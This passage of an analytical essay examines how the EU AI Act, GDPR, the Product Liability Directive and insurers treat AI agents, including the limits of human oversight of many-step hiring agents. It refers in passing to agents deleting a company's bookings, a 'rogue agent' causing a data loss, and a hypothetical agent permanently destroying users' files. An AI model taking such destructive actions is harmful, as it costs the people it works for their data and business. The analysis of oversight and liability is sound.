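The AI Act attaches duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, whereas California gives a permit to a particular company's cars. The Act lists these uses under eight areas, including employment and essential services. They include filtering job applications, judging whether a person can repay a loan, deciding on public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency calls. The Act allows all of these, but the provider, which supplies the system, must manage its risks, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, has lighter duties.

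Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its exact use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies software that scores a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that scores only companies. A program that writes a job advert from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt because its task is narrow, but it would be high-risk if it chose the skills itself.

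Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't escape the rules just by adding a person who approves the result or by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program puts CVs into a standard format, a second ranks the applicants and a third books the interviews. The first might be exempt by itself, but the Commission would treat the three as a single high-risk system.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because an office assistant that reads documents and sends emails could also screen job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the draft guidelines require providers to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An employer that turns a general assistant into a hiring system takes on the provider's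 duties.

Most of the agents in the last few sections would probably not count as high-risk. Managing a car rental company's bookings and buying airline tickets are not on the list, even though deleting the bookings can disrupt the company's business for a weekend and buying the wrong ticket can cost hundreds of dollars.

Even for listed uses, the provider usually judges whether its own system complies, and no regulator has to approve it before sale. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the technical standard on accuracy sets no threshold. Utah, by contrast, set Legion Health a numerical pass mark. Some tasks may not have a correct answer to measure against. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

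### Overseeing an agent that takes 6,000 steps

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

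Article 14 doesn't generally require prior approval. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies can be exempt from this requirement. Oversight of other systems has to suit their risk, autonomy and context.

Suppose an employer gives an agent 500 job applications. For each one, the agent takes 12 steps, such as reading the CV, checking qualifications, looking up published work, assigning a score and sending an invitation or a rejection. The agent takes 6,000 steps in total, and a recruiter checks on it once a day.

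Spending five seconds on each step would take her more than eight hours, so she looks at the final ranking instead. If the agent mistook a career break for a missing qualification at the third step, she will not see that in the ranking. She can reverse a rejection, but the applicant may have taken another job by then. If she presses stop halfway through, the agent will already have rejected some applicants under a faulty test while others are still waiting, so stopping it does not leave the process in a safe state.

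Gardhouse and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. An automatic shutdown works only if a designer has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and some actions cannot be undone.

The criticism is strong, but careful design can answer part of it. The agent could hold every rejection until the recruiter has checked a sample, and record a short reason for each score. She could then stop the agent before it does anything irreversible. Article 14 might therefore be most useful for giving providers a reason to put irreversible steps last, after a person has reviewed the agent's work. This would slow the agent down, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent.

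The recruiter's employer has duties of its own under Article 26, which the European Commission also publishes. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
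- tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and tell workers before using such a system on them

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties barely oblige an employer to carry out the oversight that the provider designed. That may be slightly overstated, because if the instructions require the employer to check 50 rejections before releasing any, skipping the check means not following them. But vague instructions would leave the employer a lot of freedom, and Article 26 expressly lets it organise the work as it likes.

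Agents depend on tools run by other companies, which are often neither model providers nor system providers and so can fall outside the Act's main categories. A company in the position of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, could greatly affect how much damage an agent does but have few duties under the Act.

National authorities can fine a company and order it to withdraw or recall a system. The EU's AI Office has similar powers when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it. The office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, whose work ranged from research policy to safety. METR, a private group that mostly tests the most advanced models for risks from agents, had 30. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the public bodies have enough expertise, partly because AI companies pay several times as much.

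### Why the rules were postponed

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the postponement is that companies did not yet know how to comply. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which give the legislators' reasoning, cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

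Governments also presented the change as good for business. In a Council press release, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called it a step towards a more competitive Europe.

The Commission had proposed a delay that depended on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards could still be late. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

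Civil-society groups objected. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital-rights organisations, argues that the change weakens the Act, encourages industry lobbying and damages the EU's credibility. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complains that the Commission produced no impact assessment and did not consult the public adequately.

The missing standards were a problem because a small company could have spent heavily on complying with its own guess about the law. But until the rules apply, employers and banks can keep using the systems, and the rules give applicants and borrowers no protection. The public will also have to wait to find out which systems are on sale. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the register of high-risk systems won't open until the second half of 2027.

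A system already on the market by December 2027 can stay on sale after that without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company could launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, though the recitals don't specify this. Agent developers would then get less protection from the exemption than makers of older software, but they would also have a reason to put off improvements.

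### When a score counts as a decision

The postponement did not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or a job application would normally qualify.

Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often provides for review after the decision has been made, and only if the affected person asks for it.

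On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had supplied a low score to a bank that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made the decision.

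The same reasoning could apply to the hiring agent. If the recruiter rejects the bottom 400 applicants without looking at them, the agent's ranking has effectively determined the outcome, even if she presses "send" herself. The court did not define how much reliance is too much, so an employer can't know in advance whether overruling the agent in 2% of cases would be enough.

In February 2025 the court added that people can ask for a meaningful explanation of how such a system used their data. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract.

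The Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. The change would allow a company to automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It was still a proposal when the Council adopted the AI amendments in June 2026.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Both laws rely on human reviewers, and a lot of evidence shows that such reviewers often miss errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. It also concluded that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

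Several experiments support the first point.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (2023) | 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI | With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% for the least experienced and from 82% to 46% for the most experienced |
| EU Joint Research Centre (2025) | 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose candidates or borrowers with AI advice | They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair |
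| Wilson and colleagues (2025) | 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models | They chose people of all races equally without AI, but favoured the group a biased model preferred up to 90% of the time |

The Joint Research Centre's study is the most relevant to the AI Act, because it tested people who do this work on two of the main uses the Act covers. In interviews, some participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so training them to recognise bias would not be enough. However, the decisions in all three experiments had no real consequences, and people may take more care when the consequences are real.

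De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging results in a study of real decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some incorrect risk scores, and staff were more likely to overrule those than the correct ones. Staff could also see other information about the family, which probably helped. A person overseeing an agent may have much less information to check it against if most of what she knows comes from the agent itself.

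Adding a person can also make an AI's decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so the AI is now probably better at many more tasks. But this finding is about average accuracy, and a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

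Green would require a public agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, and then to submit both to public review. Article 14 could require something similar, since it calls for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments.

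A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has a stop button and has completed a course, but not how many mistakes she would miss. To test that, her employer could add 20 wrongly rejected applicants to her queue. Even if she caught all 20, she might still miss up to 14% of such errors, with 95% confidence, by the exact version of the 3/*n* rule. That is weak evidence of how well she catches mistakes, but it is more than the checklist provides.

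### What the new product liability law changes

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to sue for compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive does. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 to replace a law from 1985. A claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. That includes AI systems, so the developer of a defective agent is liable much as the maker of any other defective product is. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for defects in that agent.

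Claimants also get help with evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as the agent's logs, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
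- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

If the technology's complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The delay to the AI Act weakens the second presumption. A developer can't break the Act's high-risk rules before they apply, so until December 2027 a claimant will have to find another safety rule that the agent didn't meet.

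The starting date could also cause disputes. The old law still covers products already on the market, but a substantially modified product can count as new. Developers update agents every few weeks, and courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

### Two claims from one mistake

Suppose a company releases an agent to tidy up online storage in January 2027. A faulty version mistakes originals for duplicates and permanently deletes them. On the same day, it destroys one woman's family photographs and a 12-architect firm's project drawings.

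The woman pays a specialist €900 to recover most of her pictures. She has a good claim, because the directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. Deleting the only copy of a file is probably an obvious malfunction. Even if it isn't, the court must presume a defect if the developer withholds its logs. The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude or cap its liability to her, as Doctronic originally tried to do in Utah.

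She may still recover less than she hopes. National law determines whether she gets anything for the distress of losing the pictures that nobody could restore. The directive gives her no compensation if she had a free backup, and a court could reduce the award if she carelessly ignored a warning before the deletion.

The architects spend €60,000 redrawing their plans and can claim none of it under the directive, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. An architect who works alone could claim as an individual, but still not for professional data. If a faulty product destroyed a laptop on which she kept family photographs and work drawings, she could claim for the laptop, because the directive covers property with mixed uses, but not for the drawings.

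The firm would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit damages to a few months' fees, or prove negligence under national law. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains why negligence is hard to prove against an agent's developer. The claimant must show which of several companies was responsible and that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, which is difficult because agents are unpredictable and their reasoning is opaque. Interface proposes moving responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, as British law does for self-driving cars.

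In September 2022 the Commission proposed another law that might have helped the firm, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a careless act had caused an AI's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

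Many of the likeliest mistakes by agents would not count under the Product Liability Directive even when an individual is the victim.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Recommends a dangerous dose that injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a firm's drawings | No |
| Spends €900 on the wrong ticket | No, because this is purely a financial loss |
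| Publishes someone's medical records | Not for the leak alone, though the GDPR allows a claim |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her race | Not for the discrimination alone, though equality law may allow a claim |

The directive therefore helps people harmed by medical agents and cars the most. It does little for people treated unfairly by hiring and credit agents, even though the AI Act classes hiring and credit as high-risk uses.

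Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but in early December 2026 it was unclear how many of the 27 countries would finish on time. A claimant generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the woman with the lost photographs might have to rely on a 1980s law that was not written with software or data in mind.

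## Insurers: excluding, pricing and testing agent risk

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will usually want an insurer to take on part of the cost. If every insurer refuses, the company may have to give up the activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of Iran's oil exports in 2012. The United States and its European allies cut off spill and collision insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without this insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the oil and exports fell sharply.

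Ordinary businesses face a milder version of this, because many customers won't sign a contract with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. If its insurer stops covering AI, a start-up whose agent answers a bank's customer calls must find another policy, persuade the bank to waive the requirement, or lose the contract.

Insurers can block the use of an agent only when somebody asks for proof of insurance, as Utah does with Doctronic's malpractice cover and California does with robotaxis. Nobody asks for it when an engineer turns on a coding agent's auto mode. CSIS concludes that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited, but this seems too strong for agents.

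Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes an AI system's errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent policies, which insurers priced without considering agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells separate cover for agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

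### What the exclusions remove

Most US insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from Verisk, a data company. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these and a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

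| Exclusion | Type of policy | What the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
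| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over almost any use or development of AI |

Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition fits any agent built on a language model, even when the harm comes from the agent's actions rather than its writing. In July Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

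Suppose a landlord's AI agent sorts tenants' repair requests and marks a report of a gas smell as routine. The gas explodes and injures a tenant. Under CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay because the injury arose out of the agent's mistake, and the landlord could reply that it arose out of a leaking pipe. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. Under CG 40 48, the landlord would still be covered for the injury.

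Most of the mistakes by coding and shopping agents in earlier sections lost someone money or data but injured nobody. General liability policies mostly don't cover such losses anyway. A company like PocketOS would claim on a cyber policy or on professional liability insurance, which pays when a business's faulty work costs a client money. Exclusions like Berkley's are therefore a bigger threat to companies that use agents. CSIS points out that Berkley's wording applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a claimant mentions AI in a lawsuit.

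Even a policy with no exclusion may not pay out. Coverage under some cyber and technology policies depends on what a "user" did. If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer could argue that a rogue agent was neither.

Requests to use these exclusions are much easier to count than actual use. CSIS counts more than 60 groups of insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026. But approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion and doesn't require it to. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but that it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

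Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a report that found that most insurers were still silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) said that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Probably only a minority of policies contain an AI exclusion so far, but that could change quickly as businesses renew their cover.

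Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI. A business that uses AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it, and another insurer may offer better terms. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

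### Policies that cover an agent's mistakes

A few companies sell the cover that others are removing. Several of these sellers rely on Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers take on unusual risks.

| Product | Launched | What triggers a payment, according to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | 2018 | An AI system performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla (backed by Lloyd's insurers) | April 2025 | An AI system underperforms, invents information or breaks regulations |
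| AIUC | July 2025 | An agent invents information, leaks data or infringes intellectual property |
| Testudo (backed by Lloyd's insurers) | January 2026 | Someone sues a business over its use of generative AI |

Munich Re's payout condition is the easiest to check. A developer might promise customers that its mortgage-screening tool will be right 95% of the time. If the tool is right only 90% of the time, Munich Re covers what the developer owes customers under that promise. A similar promise is harder to write for an agent that does many kinds of work.

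AIUC requires customers to pass an outside audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for agent safety and reliability, with new tests every quarter. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to insure them under such a policy.

The incentive may be weaker than Kvist suggests. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies AIUC, Armilla and Testudo as managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers put up most or all of the money for claims. Such a company can lose its backers if it chooses customers badly, but it doesn't bear the whole loss. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the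 remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Cover is still small. Armilla advertises up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AXA XL's cyber add-on for generative AI is available only to businesses that develop or deploy their own models, so a company that only uses ChatGPT can't buy it.

There is also little evidence of how these policies work in practice. Leung and colleagues compared 26 products and exclusions, using mostly public marketing and filings, and warn that the contracts may cover less than advertised. They found no published loss figures for any of the new products, and no payout for an agent's mistake appears to be on the public record. They also compared the products with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which caused none of the incidents,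 while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Sellers may be covering the risks they can define most easily.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the gap to close. They consider worries about insuring AI exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that don't mention AI already cover much of the liability, and cyber insurance also started small before becoming a $16.6 billion business in the US. Their prediction is reasonable for the long term, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and companies are adopting agents much faster than that.

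### Why a shared model raises the price

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from an agent this year. Their insurer should expect ten losses, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

The total would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the agents ran on one model and caused losses only when that model had a particular fault, the expected loss would still be $10 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $1 billion in the other.

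To cover claims in all but one year in 200, an insurer needs $19 million if losses are independent and the full $1 billion if they come from a shared fault. Suppose premiums supply the first $10 million and investors supply the rest in return for 8% a year. Each company's annual premium would then be about $10,700 if losses are independent and about $89,200 if they come from a shared fault. Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

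Real losses fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* companies each have a probability *p* of losing *L*, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' losses, the standard deviation is

*L* × √(*n p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

| Correlation between companies | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
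| 0.1 | $10 million | $31.6 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $99.5 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between losses more than triples the standard deviation. When losses are independent, adding customers shrinks the standard deviation towards zero as a share of the expected loss, but with a correlation of 0.01 it never falls much below the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

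Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so some correlation between customers' losses is unavoidable. But a fault in a model won't necessarily harm every customer who uses it. If a model became more likely to delete files, a company whose systems delay every deletion for 48 hours would probably lose very little. Insurers therefore have a reason to reward safeguards that work even when the model fails.

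Insurers can also exclude faults shared by many customers or cap what they pay. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one model failure hits many customers at once. Even AI developers can't buy much cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

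Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens, which for a hurricane can mean reaching a set wind speed. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI, since a model might go offline for a day and cost little, or stay online and do a lot of damage.

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurance can cover at most roughly $50 billion per catastrophe, beyond which only a government can pay. They and CSIS both cite as a model the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the US. Under the Act, each operator carries its own insurance, all operators share the next layer of losses after an accident, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of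 dollars.

A government backstop is harder to design for AI than for about a hundred nuclear reactors at known sites, because one model may be built into millions of business processes. A backstop could also weaken developers' incentive to prevent a disaster. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one now but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. China's government moved sooner, naming AI a priority for specialised insurance in March 2026 and calling for a national system of risk reserves.

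### Could insurers set the pace better than regulators?

An insurer can charge more for a riskier agent, while a regulator usually has to approve or refuse it. Suppose separate passwords for live systems would cut a company's risk of a $1 million loss from 1% to 0.4%. If the insurer lowers the premium by $6,000, the drop in expected loss, a company that can make the change for $4,000 will do so, and one that would spend $8,000 will keep paying the higher premium. A regulator would need to know both companies' costs to get the same result.

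An insurer can also ask for logs and security tests that a company would be reluctant to give a regulator. Unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous customer. It can change its conditions at the next renewal, while the FDA's key guidance on AI devices took years. If an insurer withdraws cover, the company can legally keep running the agent but must bear any losses itself.

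Insurers have sometimes made new technology safer. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Anaesthesia is perhaps the best example, because the insurers' contribution is clear. As malpractice premiums rose, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied confidential claims to find out what was harming patients. They published safer practices, and doctors who adopted them got discounts of 15% to 25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment, which arrived during the same period, also contributed to the decline.

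Several of these successes also depended on the law. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers insure their workers. Governments also later wrote Underwriters Laboratories' standards into law.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, they may have financed more attacks. Agent insurance could easily develop the same problems, because an insurer that demands expensive tests can lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues argue that every insurer would also benefit from a shared record of incidents, but each would rather keep its own data private.

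Insurers know much less about agents than they did about anaesthesia. If an insurer sells 100 policies and gets no claims in a year, it can conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that the annual claim rate is probably below 3%. For a $1 million loss, the fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $30,000. By the time the insurer has more data, its customers will have changed models. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents per use of AI fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the largest losses are growing, which is important because a few large losses can matter more to an insurer than many small ones.

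Liability does little to deter harm that a company can't afford to pay for. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, even if its agent causes $50 million of damage, so it has little reason to insure the other $48 million. Mandatory insurance would help, but only up to the limits insurers are willing to sell. Contracts further weaken the incentive to prevent harm. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the company best placed to fix a faulty model may pay only a small part of the loss.

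Making companies pay for every harm, whether or not they were careless, would strengthen the incentive. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that the usual argument for this ignores the cost of insurance.

Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim. If a hiring agent misreads a career break, the rejected applicant will probably never find out, so even a thousand such mistakes might not raise the employer's premium. Insurance is therefore best suited to losses like PocketOS's, where the victim notices immediately and an insurer could afford to pay. It is a poor substitute for rules on hiring, benefits or weapons.

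From July 2027, Connecticut may license up to five private organisations to check AI systems against safety outcomes that the state sets. Participation is voluntary for developers, and a pass carries some weight as evidence if someone sues. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects to the general model because developers would choose and pay their own examiners, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state licenses the examiners and polices their independence, though Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded its report. Insurers could provide a further check, since they would have good reason to stop trusting an examiner whose approved systems kept leading to claims.
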